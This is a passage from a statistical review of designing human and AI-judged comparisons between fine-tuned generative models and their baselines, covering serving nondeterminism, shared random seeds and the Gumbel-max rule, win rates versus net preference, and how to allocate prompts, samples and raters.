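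Image models have no comparable fix. Conde and colleagues traced the first differences to particular operations in three models, but correcting those operations did not make the whole process independent of the batch.

### How the serving setup can bias a human study

If batching produces a different but equally good image, it has much the same effect as a new seed. Nobody can reproduce the study exactly, but its expected win rate stays the same. But if batching makes some images worse, as it did with the scoreboard, the model that ran in batches loses votes for a reason unrelated to its training.

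This could easily happen by accident. A team might generate its aligned model's images one at a time in bf16, but get the baseline's images from a hosted service that runs in batches and uses fp8. Suppose the two models are equally good, and batching spoils the baseline's image on 5% of prompts. If raters always reject the spoiled images and split evenly on the rest, the aligned model wins 52.5% of comparisons. Its lead of 5 percentage points is larger than the 3.4-point lead that Pham and colleagues reported for their model.

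The 5% is invented. Conde and colleagues used no human raters, so their results cannot show how far a real win rate would move.

Running both models on the same type of GPU, with the same software, number format and batch size, removes the obvious imbalance. Some may remain, because fine-tuning can change how sensitive a model is to rounding. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a model to widen the gap between its two leading tokens, and the share of its answers that changed with batching fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Ordinary preference training, which doesn't target this gap, could have a smaller or opposite effect. Rounding differences can also weaken a comparison in which both models use the same seed.

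Matching the setups is the right choice for measuring the effect of fine-tuning. A study comparing two finished products should instead test each one as its users will receive it, and the win rate will then reflect both training and serving.

### Commercial models without a seed

Researchers have much less control over models that run only on a company's servers. *AtelierEval* (2026) reports that most commercial image models, including DALL-E and NanoBanana, do not let users set a seed. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide lists size, quality, format and compression as options for customising an image. The sample response in OpenAI's technical reference contains a revised prompt but no seed. Some services rewrite the prompt before generating the image, so the model may not receive the researchers' exact words.

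Researchers can still draw several samples by repeating a request. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) shows eight images that an OpenAI model returned for one prompt. The images differed, but their layouts were more alike than those from the open models in the same paper.

However, repeated requests may not give independent samples. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of cultural sensitivity in image models, reports that Google's Gemini app returned suspiciously similar images for similar prompts sent within a short time, even to different users. The researchers suspected that the service was reusing stored results but could not confirm it. Downloading an image could also change details such as clothing and faces. The researchers evaluated the downloaded versions.

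Researchers therefore need to archive the exact outputs that the raters judged. The seed and the serving setup are still worth recording, but only the saved outputs let another team show new raters what the first ones saw. The archive should contain image files as they appeared on the raters' screens, without further compression or resizing, and complete text answers with their full prompts, including anything the software adds. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different answers on different GPUs for that reason alone.

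## Giving both models the same seed

A study can reduce the effect of chance by generating both models' outputs from the same random draws. If a seed happens to suit a prompt, both models benefit, and the difference between them stays much the same. This works best when the two models are similar, such as a lightly fine-tuned model and its baseline. But sharing draws also produces more ties and can change the win rate even though neither model has changed.

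Simulation researchers call the technique common random numbers. For example, they might compare two ways of running a queue by sending the same simulated customers through both. Wen (2026), in *Fast A/B/n Testing*, cites work on it from as early as 1975.

### Why shared draws reduce the noise

Suppose raters score one output from each model for the same prompt. Call the aligned model's score A and the baseline's score B. Each score is its long-run average plus a deviation, a or b, that depends on the random draws. The difference A − B therefore misses its own average by a − b, and the square of that error is

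(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaging over all possible draws gives the variance of the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive when the two scores tend to be high together and low together. With independent draws, it is zero for any given prompt. Sharing draws lowers the variance if it makes the covariance positive, and would raise it if it made the covariance negative. The average difference stays the same because each model's outputs still have the same distribution.

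If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). The number of samples needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so a correlation of 0.75 would require 75% fewer samples than uncorrelated scores. This gain adds to any from giving both models the same prompts, but sharing a seed doesn't reduce disagreement between raters.

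### How two models share random draws

Two diffusion models share random draws by starting from the same noise. If the sampler adds fresh noise between steps, they must share that too. A fine-tuned model normally uses arrays of the same shape as its baseline, so the same seed produces the same noise, provided the software draws the numbers in the same order. Models that use arrays of different shapes cannot share noise directly.

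The early steps probably matter most for keeping the two images alike. In *Images Talk Back*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 400 pairs of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX. Both images in a pair came from the same model and prompt but different seeds, and only one matched the prompt. The team then copied some of the network's internal signals from the successful run into the failed one. Copying during the first 8 of 40 steps fixed about two-thirds as many images as copying throughout, while late copying rarely changed the outcome. Two models that behave alike in the early steps should therefore tend to succeed and fail on the same seeds, and fine-tuning that alters those steps would weaken that tendency.

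Language models can share draws through the Gumbel-max rule. For every token t in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number V_t between 0 and 1 and converts it into Gumbel noise, U_t = −log(−log V_t). It adds this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability p_t and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = argmax over t of (log p_t + U_t)

The rule picks each token with exactly its probability p_t. To share draws, both models use the same noise values at the same position in the answer. In this invented example, fine-tuning has slightly changed the probabilities of three tokens:

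| Token | Shared noise | Baseline probability | Baseline total | Fine-tuned probability | Fine-tuned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.2 | 60% | −0.31 | 55% | −0.40 |
| "a" | 1.1 | 30% | −0.10 | 35% | 0.05 |
| "one" | 0.5 | 10% | −1.80 | 10% | −1.80 |

Both models pick "a". Over many draws, they would pick the same token 94.5% of the time with shared noise, but only 44.5% with independent noise. The rule also has counterfactual stability, which means that with the noise fixed, the fine-tuned model can pick a different token from the baseline only if that token's probability has grown by a larger factor than that of the baseline's token.

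Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that PyTorch's default sampler follows the Gumbel-max rule. Running both models with the same seed can therefore be enough to make them share random numbers. The program should reset the random number generator for each prompt, because otherwise, if one model gave a shorter answer, the two would use different random numbers on every later prompt. Some samplers instead use a single random number to choose from a list of cumulative probabilities. Corvelo Benz and colleagues expect sharing random numbers to help with these samplers too, but less.

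Each noise value belongs to a particular token, so the models need a common vocabulary, and a fine-tuned model usually keeps the vocabulary of its baseline. Small additions are easy to handle. For example, version 0.3 of Mistral 7B has 768 control tokens that earlier versions lack, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave those tokens zero probability in the earlier versions. For models with unrelated vocabularies, researchers could first convert each model into one that writes a character at a time, but the available conversions use approximations, which might change how the models compare. Sharing noise also requires access to the token probabilities, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial models.

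Even with a common vocabulary and shared noise, the two models' long answers usually diverge. Once the models pick different tokens, the same noise acts on different probabilities. If two models pick the same token 99.5% of the time while their texts still match, their answers will be identical after 100 tokens 61% of the time, but after 500 tokens only 8% of the time. Answers that have diverged may still share an opening or an approach, so their quality can remain somewhat correlated.

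### Savings on automatically scored tests

Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that sharing the seed reduces the variance when every answer is one of two tokens and each model has some chance of giving either one. When there are more than two possible one-token answers, they prove it only for models with sufficiently similar probabilities.

They then tested the method on multiple-choice questions in college computer science, with ten seeds per question. To estimate the difference in accuracy between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to within about 0.034, they needed 40% fewer samples with shared draws. For more similar models, the reduction reached 75%. For some pairs of very different models, the scores were almost uncorrelated and sharing draws gave essentially no benefit.

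The saving also depended on the task. Among pairs of Qwen models, sharing the seed cut the number of samples needed by at least 10% for about 61% of pairs on school mathematics, 40% on college computer science and 32% on programming. The programs were much longer than the one-number and one-letter answers in the other two tests, which may partly explain the lower figure for programming.

### More ties and a different win rate

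Sharing draws has a less obvious effect when raters choose between two outputs. Suppose a prompt has a better answer and a worse one, and raters always recognise the better one. The aligned model gives the better answer with probability 0.6 and the baseline with probability 0.5.

With independent draws, the aligned model wins when it gives the better answer and the baseline gives the worse one, which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. It loses with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. With shared draws and the Gumbel-max rule, the aligned model gives the better answer every time the baseline does, and on a further 10% of draws. It therefore never loses:

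| Draws | Wins | Losses | Ties | Net preference | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 20% | 50% | +10 points | 60% |
| Shared | 10% | 0% | 90% | +10 points | 100% |

The net preference is the same, but the win rate without ties rises from 60% to 100%. A reader who saw only the 100% would think the aligned model was far better, even though it gives the worse answer 40% of the time.

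Shared draws make the net preference much more precise. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the variance of one comparison falls from 0.49 to 0.09. With 100 prompts like this one, the standard error falls from 7 percentage points to 3.

That gain disappears if raters judge each pair once and must choose even when the answers are identical. If they guess at random in those cases, the aligned model's win rate is 55% and each comparison has a variance of 0.99, whether or not the models share a seed. The guesses add back the noise that sharing the seed removed. Having more raters judge each pair would average out the guesses, but recording ties avoids the problem entirely.

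Corvelo Benz and colleagues looked for these effects in open-ended conversation. They gave six Llama models 500 questions that people had asked chatbots, with ten seeds and an instruction to answer briefly. GPT-4o compared the answers and could declare a tie. The results therefore show how the design affects an AI judge, not human judges.

Win rates were generally lower with shared draws, because there were more ties and the researchers counted wins as a share of all comparisons, including ties. One of the six models was an 8-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the same weights stored less precisely. It tied with the original 24% more often when the two shared draws.

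With independent draws, these two models had average win rates of 38.25% and 38.63% against the other five, too close to separate, so they tied for first place. With shared draws, the rates were 35.62% and 36.70%, and the original ranked first alone. In the Qwen family, shared draws also separated a 7-billion-parameter model from its 8-bit version, but the 8-bit version had the higher win rate, 32.11% to 31.48%. Gaps this small might reverse on another 500 questions.

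### How sharing can change a ranking

An example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues shows that sharing a seed can reverse a ranking of three models, even with unlimited samples. It uses two prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The win rates below are shares of all comparisons, including ties, averaged over both prompts and both opponents. The last column, calculated from the same probabilities, gives the average net preference, which is the same whether or not the models share a seed.

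| Model | Better answer, prompt 1 | Better answer, prompt 2 | Win rate, independent draws | Win rate, shared draws | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.45% | 5.25% | +0.75 points |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.68% | 2.25% | −0.75 points |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.23% | 3.00% | 0.00 points |

Model 3 ranks first with independent draws and Model 1 ranks last. With shared draws, Model 1 ranks first and Model 2 last.

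Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in existing evaluations may come from the randomness of generation. In this example, it also comes from the choice of measure. A win rate that ignores losses favours Model 3. With independent draws, Model 3 wins 16.23% of its comparisons and loses just as many, while Model 1 wins 15.45% and loses 14.70%. Ranking by net preference puts Model 1 first, Model 3 second and Model 2 last in both designs, which matches the order of their average chances of giving the better answer.

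### Which question each design answers

Using shared rather than independent seeds can change net preference. It didn't in these examples because each prompt had only two possible levels of quality. Suppose instead that a baseline and a fine-tuned image model each produce poor, fair and good images equally often. On any given seed, the fine-tuned model's image is fair if the baseline's is poor, good if the baseline's is fair, and poor if the baseline's is good. With independent seeds, net preference is zero because both models produce the same mix of images. With shared seeds, the fine-tuned model wins two-thirds of the comparisons and loses one-third, for a net preference of +33 points.

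Such a neat reversal is unlikely in practice, but it shows that the result of a side-by-side comparison can depend on how the draws are paired. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a judge prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A. If two models each give the three answers equally often, they tie on average when their draws are independent. But one way of pairing the draws makes the first model win every time, and another makes it lose every time.

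People who use a model never see paired draws, so independent draws are the direct way to compare the models on a typical single output. Luck in the draws is part of what users experience, so controlling for it, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues would, changes what this comparison measures.

Shared draws suit a developer who wants to know what fine-tuning changed. Each pair shows what the two models do with the same noise, which makes small improvements and new faults easier to spot. But the win rate depends on how the noise is shared as well as on the models, so another sampler could give a different figure. Studies should therefore report which design they used, and readers shouldn't compare a win rate from shared draws with one from independent draws.

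The conflict disappears if raters score each output separately and the study reports the difference in average scores. The expected difference is the same whether or not the models share a seed, so sharing one can improve precision without changing the quantity being estimated. However, separate ratings are usually less consistent than side-by-side choices, as Otani and colleagues acknowledged.

### Image studies with shared seeds

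Image researchers often share seeds when they compare ways of running the same model. Yang and colleagues tested methods for making an image generator follow its prompt more closely, and gave every method the same prompts and seeds. One test used 553 prompts with six seeds each, and another used 800 prompts with four seeds each. These tests used automatic scores.

*It Takes Two to Tango* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025) used human raters to test a method that combines two parallel samplers to improve images made in few steps. For each of three image models, 33 people saw 25 pairs of images and chose the higher-quality image in each. Both images in a pair came from the same seed, one with the new method and one without. On average, people chose the new method's image in 65%, 64% and 61% of pairs for the three models.

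The study had no pairs with different seeds, so it cannot show how much sharing a seed helped. Its results also come from only 25 random draws per model.

A shared seed does not guarantee similar images, even when the model's weights are identical. With Stable Diffusion, the new method often changed the image's content substantially, and Cisneros-Velarde found it hard to see a clear difference in quality, so the human study excluded that model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could make the two images differ at least as much.

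### How far fine-tuning can move a model

Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly a language model moves away from its baseline during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a form of reinforcement learning and compared the original with versions saved after 10, 50 and 250 steps. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 16 sets of answers.

Their main method pairs whole answers instead of tokens. The program draws an answer from the baseline and calculates its probability under both models. If the answer is at least as probable under the trained model as under the baseline, the program uses it for both. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the trained model with a probability equal to the trained model's probability divided by the baseline's. If it rejects the answer, it draws a replacement from the answers that training has made more probable. Each model still produces every answer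 with the same probability as if it were sampled alone, and no other way of pairing would make the two models' answers match more often.

Even so, matches soon became rare. Based on the published counts, the two models gave different answers in about 18% of draws after 10 steps, 68% after 50 and 88% after 250. But after 250 steps, an AI judge rated the trained model's quality only 0.32 to 0.35 points higher on a ten-point scale.

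Sharing randomness still helped after the answers stopped matching. Across the three comparisons with the baseline combined, shared Gumbel noise reduced the variance by 23% to 32%, and the whole-answer method reduced it by 40% to 49%. In a separate test with much smaller updates to the same starting model, the reductions were about 64% and 90%, respectively.

These figures come from one small language model with answers of up to 768 tokens, and ordinary preference training may change a model more or less than this. Researchers can measure the benefit directly in a pilot study by generating outputs from both models with several shared seeds per prompt, having people score them, and checking how strongly the two models' scores correlate within each prompt. If the correlation is near zero, sharing seeds would help little.

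### Reusing judgements of identical outputs

When both models produce the same text, one judgement can serve for both. A study that reports only the difference between the models may not need to judge that text at all, because its score would cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues built this into a method called CAFA, which identifies the scores needed for the final result before requesting any. They compared it with the usual practice of scoring each distinct answer once. When the baseline was compared with the model after 10 steps, CAFA removed 60% to 80% of the remaining scores without changing the result. After 250 steps, it removed only 6% to 7%. If the study also reports the baseline's average score, the scores no longer cancel and CAFA no longer reduces the number needed.

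Combining whole-answer pairing with CAFA cut the total cost of generation and scoring by 46% to 51% at similar precision. The scores came from AI judges, so the saving could be larger with human raters, whose judgements usually cost more.

Wen extends the idea to several models. Testing J models separately on T prompts takes J × T judgements. If models that give the same answer share one judgement, the total can fall towards T. With three or more models, it is not always possible to maximise the matches between every pair at the same time. Wen's method therefore links the models in a tree, perhaps connecting each version to the most similar one, and maximises the matches along each link. The number of judgements is then T plus the number of mismatches along the links.

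In a simulation with 12 language models and artificially noisy feedback, the tree method reduced the variance of the differences by about 67% compared with independent tests that used the same number of judgements. The reduction was about 31% with six models on a multiple-choice test. Neither experiment used human feedback, and Wen notes that the method would help little with models that almost never agree.

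Two image models almost never produce exactly the same picture, so this saving applies mainly to text. In a side-by-side study, researchers can record identical answers as ties without showing them to raters, but they must include those ties in the total. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, raters would need to judge only about 10 pairs in every 100. If researchers left out the other 90, a 10-point lead would look like a win in every comparison.

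## How many prompts, samples and raters a study needs

Most studies can collect only a limited number of judgements, so researchers must decide how to spread them. A thousand judgements could come from 20 people who all rate the same 50 pairs of outputs, or from 1,000 pairs that are each rated by one person. The second design usually gives a much more precise estimate of which model people prefer on average, because extra raters cannot correct for an unlucky choice of prompts or samples. But the pairs must be divided among enough different people, and some goals require many ratings of the same output.

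### The variance of an average preference

Suppose each judgement compares one output from each model and counts as +1 if the rater prefers the aligned model, −1 if the rater prefers the baseline and 0 for a tie. The average of these scores is the net preference. A study with P prompts, S pairs of samples per prompt and R raters per pair collects P × S × R judgements, and the variance of its average is

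Var = V_p/P + V_s/(PS) + V_r/(PSR)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. The prompt component, V_p, measures how much the aligned model's true advantage varies between prompts. The sample component, V_s, measures how much the advantage varies between pairs of samples for the same prompt. The rating component, V_r, measures how much people's judgements of the same pair differ. The formula assumes that the study draws its prompts at random and uses new seeds for every prompt and a new rater for every judgement.

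As an invented example, let the components be 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. They add up to 0.70, which is the variance of a single judgement when the two models are nearly level and about 30% of judgements are ties. The table shows four ways to spend 1,000 judgements:

| Prompts | Pairs per prompt | Raters per pair | Prompt term | Sample term | Rating term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 | 0.0004 | 0.080 |
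| 50 | 5 | 4 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.057 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.026 |

The rating term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of judgements. The other two terms depend on how many prompts and pairs the study uses. With 50 prompts and one pair each, the standard error is 8 percentage points, and even an unlimited number of raters would lower it only to 7.7. A study with 110 prompts, one pair per prompt and one rater per pair would match the first design's precision with about a ninth of the judgements.

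The second and third designs both use 250 pairs and four raters per pair. The third is more precise because its pairs come from 250 prompts instead of 50.

A study can leave out the prompt term if its results are meant to describe only its own prompts. The NIST report makes a similar distinction between a fixed test and the wider population of questions. Without the prompt term, the four standard errors become 0.066, 0.035, 0.035 and 0.024. Five pairs for each of 50 prompts are then as precise as one pair for each of 250, but the result can't be generalized to other prompts.

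If prompts, pairs and judgements cost different amounts, the cheapest design for a given precision has approximately

S = √(V_s/V_p × cost of a prompt / cost of a pair)

R = √(V_r/V_s × cost of a pair / cost of a judgement)

In the example, both ratios of components equal 2. If generating a pair costs as much as judging it, the best R is 1.4, so one or two raters per pair is about right. If generating a pair costs eight times as much as judging it, perhaps because each answer takes a language model an hour, the best R is 4. If an expert has to write each prompt, at eight times the cost of generating a pair, the best S is 4.

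### Reusing seeds and raters

Many studies use the same seeds for every prompt, or have each rater judge many pairs. Both practices add a term that more prompts cannot shrink:

Var = V_p/P + V_s/(PS) + V_r/(PSR) + V_seed/S + V_rater/J

V_seed measures how much a seed favours one model across all prompts, and S is now the number of seeds in the whole study. V_rater measures how much a rater favours one model across all pairs, for instance because the rater likes the bright colours introduced by fine-tuning. J is the number of different raters in the study, assuming they share the work equally. V_s and V_r now cover only the variation that remains after removing these general effects.

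Even a small general seed effect can matter in a large study. Suppose this effect accounts for 0.002 of the example's sample component of 0.20. If the study with 1,000 prompts uses one seed throughout, its standard error doubles from 0.026 to 0.052.

Suppose instead that 0.04 of the 0.40 rating component comes from raters' general leanings. With 20 raters who judge 50 pairs each, the standard error of the study with 1,000 prompts is again 0.052. With four raters who judge 250 pairs each, it is 0.103, which is higher than for any design in the table. Both designs use one rater per pair, so a study needs to report how many people took part as well as how many judged each pair.

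Giving both models the same seed on a given prompt can reduce V_s, as the previous section explained, even if the study uses a new seed for every prompt.

### Estimating the components

With one pair per prompt and one judgement per pair, researchers can calculate the overall standard error but cannot estimate how much of the variation comes from prompts, samples and raters separately. To do that, they need a pilot with at least two pairs per prompt and two raters per pair.

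The average variance between judgements of the same pair estimates V_r. The variance between the average scores of pairs for the same prompt contains V_s + V_r/R, so researchers subtract V_r/R to estimate V_s. The variance between the average scores of prompts contains V_p + V_s/S + V_r/(SR), so they subtract the last two terms to estimate V_p.

Skipping these subtractions can make the prompt component look much larger than it is. With the example's components and a pilot of two pairs and two raters, the prompt averages would have a variance of 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30, three times the true prompt component. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested a similar correction on language models that each answered 500 mathematics problems five times. Without the correction, the estimated variance between problems had a typical error of 70%, and even drawing 2,000 problems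 from that set did not fix the error.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the prompt component. With 30 prompts, the observed variance of 0.30 would have a standard error of about 0.08, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from zero to 0.25. It is therefore sensible to plan the main study for a range of values.

Researchers in educational testing call this approach generalizability theory. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, describes its two stages. A "G-study" estimates the variance components, and a "D-study" uses them to predict how dependable the scores would be with different numbers of prompts, models or runs.

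*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to essays. With one human rater, each writer had to complete at least four prompts per type of task for the scores to reach the target reliability. With two raters, two prompts were enough. Both designs need four ratings per type of task, so here extra raters substituted well for extra prompts. However, the aim was to score individual writers, who must write another essay for each extra prompt.

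The same study shows that AI ratings are a poor source of variance components for a human study. When people rated the essays, the variance in average difficulty between prompts was 0.090 for one type of task and 0.103 for the other. When AI models rated them, it was 0.013 and zero. A pilot with AI judges could therefore make the choice of prompts seem almost irrelevant when it has a large effect on human ratings.

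### Questions and answers in automatic tests

Wang's main experiments compare the variation between prompts with the variation between samples across more than 100,000 pairs of language models. A program or an answer key marks each answer, so the experiments do not measure variation from human ratings. Wang calls the uncertainty from the choice of questions "data noise" and the uncertainty from a model giving different answers to the same question "prediction noise".

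For most pairs of models, prediction noise was larger than data noise. On the 500 mathematics problems, where each model gave about 1,000 answers per problem, the standard error due to the choice of problems was typically less than half of that due to the answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates how large a difference between two typical models must be to reach statistical significance:

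| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Treat the two models' scores as independent | 11 points |
| Compare the models problem by problem | 8 points |
| Compare problem by problem and average many answers | 2 to 4 points |

If the same proportions held in a human study, adding samples per prompt would help nearly as much as adding prompts. A standard error half as large means a variance a quarter as large, so V_s would be at least four times V_p. If we ignore rating variation and take V_s as exactly four times V_p, using four pairs per prompt instead of one would cut the standard error by 37%, while using four times as many prompts would cut it by 50%. Extra samples are therefore a good choice when suitable prompts are scarce.

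Wang notes that all the data come from tests of correctness, so it is uncertain whether the proportions hold for other kinds of evaluation. The balance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, although the total stayed about the same. In a preference study, fine-tuning might improve portraits and spoil landscapes, which would increase the prompt component.

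Wang also criticises the common practice of repeating a whole test and reporting the standard deviation of the average scores. That standard deviation measures prediction noise but not data noise, because every run uses the same questions. The standard deviations across five seeds that Niu and colleagues reported for image models have the same limitation.

Comparing average scores across repeated tests is also an inefficient way to measure prediction noise. Wang simulated five runs of 100 questions and estimated the noise both from the variance between the five average scores and from the variance between the five answers to each question. The first estimate was about 500 times as variable as the second. The second method works only if each question gets its own random draws. It would miss any effect a seed has on all questions at once, and the effect of a training run, which influences every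 answer.

### Resampling human ratings of images

Otani and colleagues provide direct evidence from human ratings. They ranked four image models on small sets of captions, drawing 500 random sets of each size from a pool of 1,000 captions. The models all dated from 2022 or earlier, and each generated one image per caption. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5.

The paper gives two different figures for the number of captions needed for a stable ranking. Its description of the experiment puts the number at more than 100 prompts for these four models, but an earlier passage cites the same experiment as evidence that a stable ranking takes more than 500 samples.

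Both figures may be reasonable, because the number of prompts needed depends on how close the models' scores are. The raters scored each image for realism and for how well it matched the caption. The two closest models on realism differed by 0.37 points, while the two closest on matching differed by only 0.18. The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so if the scores vary by a similar amount, the closer pair requires about four times as many prompts. Otani and colleagues do not offer this explanation.

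Neither figure is a safe minimum for comparing a fine-tuned model with its baseline, because the two may score much closer together than the four models in this experiment. If they differed by 0.09 points, the study would need about four times as many prompts. The experiment also used only one image per model and caption, so its results combine the effects of prompts and samples and cannot show which was larger.

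In the team's other test, generated images sometimes outscored photographs when only a few ratings were counted. That test used just 13 photographs and 13 images that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. Because these images never changed, the test measured only the variation between ratings.

For studies with a small budget, Otani and colleagues suggest a difference of more than 0.5 points as a cautious threshold. That threshold would be too strict for a large study. Photographs beat Stable Diffusion by only 0.43 points on matching the caption, but across all 1,000 captions a difference of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

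### Statistical power

The standard error determines how large a difference a study can detect. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors at the usual 5% significance threshold. The best of the four designs in the first table has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so it could detect a net preference of about 7 points with 80% power. To detect the 3.4-point lead that Pham and colleagues reported, a study with the same variance components would need about 4,700 prompts with one judgement each.

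*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends calculating power by simulation. Researchers assume a true difference and realistic amounts of variation, generate thousands of artificial datasets, and run the planned statistical test on each. Power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction.

If 65% of all people prefer system B to system A, a study that asks 100 people has a power of over 80%, but one that asks 25 has a power of only about 30%. Low power also exaggerates significant results. With 25 people, a standard two-sided test requires at least 18 votes for B, or 72%, for significance, so every significant result in favour of B overstates the true figure of 65%.

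Card and colleagues then simulated studies in which people rate generated text on a scale. They converted several large sets of human ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, estimated the variation in them, and chose one high-variance and one low-variance setting. Their model lets raters differ in how strict they are and in how much they favour one system, and it lets the systems' relative quality vary between items.

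At EMNLP 2019, a conference on language technology, the most common design had three raters and 100 items. In the high-variance setting, which was typical of most of the datasets, this design had adequate power only if the true difference was at least about 0.2, a fifth of the scale. In the low-variance setting, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took ten or more raters per item.

These results depend on an assumption that is easy to miss: every simulated rater judges every item. A study with three raters per item therefore has only three raters in total. In the high-variance setting, a rater's leaning towards one system has a standard deviation of 0.11, the difference between the systems varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.14, and individual ratings have a remaining standard deviation of 0.26. The variance of the measured difference is then

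0.11²/3 + 0.14²/100 + 2 × 0.26²/300 ≈ 0.0040 + 0.0002 + 0.0005 = 0.0047

The 2 appears because each rater scores both systems' outputs. The standard error is 0.068, and 2.8 times that is 0.19, which agrees with the simulation. The three raters' leanings account for 86% of the variance. If the same three people rated 1,000 items instead of 100, the standard error would fall only to 0.064. If 30 people each rated ten of the original 100 items, still with three ratings per item, it would fall to 0.032.

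Card and colleagues conclude that many human evaluations need more raters per item. In their simulations, however, increasing the raters per item also increases the total number of raters, and most of the benefit in the high-variance setting comes from that larger total.

### One rating per item or many

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommend a single rating per item in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. For their study of machine translation, they used nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in translated passages. A formula converted the errors into scores. Three raters had judged each document, so the team could simulate many smaller studies by selecting some of the ratings.

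In simulated studies of translation systems, collecting one rating per item gave consistently more stable results than collecting two ratings per item on half as many documents, for the same total number of ratings. A repeat study counted as a match if it put every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study in the same order. The finding held for both English to German and English to Chinese.

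The variance formula predicts this result. Seven translators in one language pair and six in the other shared the work, so a second rating per item added no new people. The second rating reduced the variance due to differences between ratings of the same translation, but halving the number of documents increased the variance due to differences between documents.

Riley and colleagues also found that the same person should rate every system's translation of a given document. For English-to-German translation, this made studies about twice as stable as assigning translations without regard to the rater. A strict rater then lowers all the systems' scores together, so the differences between them change little. Side-by-side comparisons already have this advantage because one person sees both outputs.

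Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile within a fixed budget. With one of their measures, even 1,000 items required at least 25 ratings each to show a significant difference between two models. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the work to categorical answers, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". For each dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough with at least one measure, but the smallest sufficient budget almost always required more than ten ratings per item.

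In these simulations, a model labels or rates items such as social media comments, and the researchers want to know how closely its answers match the range of answers people give. In a preference study, people instead judge the model's outputs, and the researchers want to know the average judgement.

Testing whether a model reproduces the spread of human opinion requires repeated ratings and repeated model answers for each comment. Suppose that for every comment in a set, 60% of people would call it toxic and 40% would not. Model A reproduces this split by answering "toxic" at random 60% of the time, while Model B always answers "toxic". If the researchers collect one human rating and one answer from each model per comment, Model A matches the human 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and Model B matches 60% of the time. Model B looks better, and adding more comments does not change that. With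 100 human ratings and 100 answers from each model per comment, the researchers can see that Model A answers "toxic" about as often as people do and that Model B does so far too often.

A net preference doesn't have this problem. If 60% of people prefer the aligned model's output and the rest prefer the baseline's, a single random rater gives an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the same as the expected average of 100 raters. One rating per pair is noisy but correct on average, and the noise in the overall estimate shrinks as the number of pairs grows.

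Research on rater disagreement found that the best design depends on the measure. When Homan and colleagues counted the items on which one model came closer than the other to people's average rating, adding items helped more than adding ratings. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) similarly recommends more items for checking whether a model agrees with the majority, and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

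Homan and colleagues assumed that ratings of different items are independent, as if each person had rated only one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used datasets that recorded who gave each rating, including one in which all 123 raters judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations.

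When their simulation kept each person's ratings together, the evidence for a difference in accuracy weakened, with the p-value at 5,000 ratings of the conversations rising from 0.019 to 0.045. In another dataset, the same raters had judged comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches together raised the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. One rating per comment worked best in both cases, so allowing for raters' habits increased the number of ratings needed without making repeated ratings better for that measure.

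| Work | Goal | Treatment of raters | Recommended use of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Rank systems by average quality | Six or seven professionals share the items | More items, one rating each |
| Card and colleagues | Detect a difference in average ratings | Every rater judges every item | More raters and more items |
| Homan and colleagues | Compare models with people's range of answers | Ratings of different items are independent | Up to 100 ratings per item for some measures, more items for others |
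| *Forest vs Tree* | The same, for answers in categories | Ratings of different items are independent | Usually more than ten ratings per item |
| *Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* | The same, for answers in categories | Each person's ratings stay together | Larger budgets, often with more raters |

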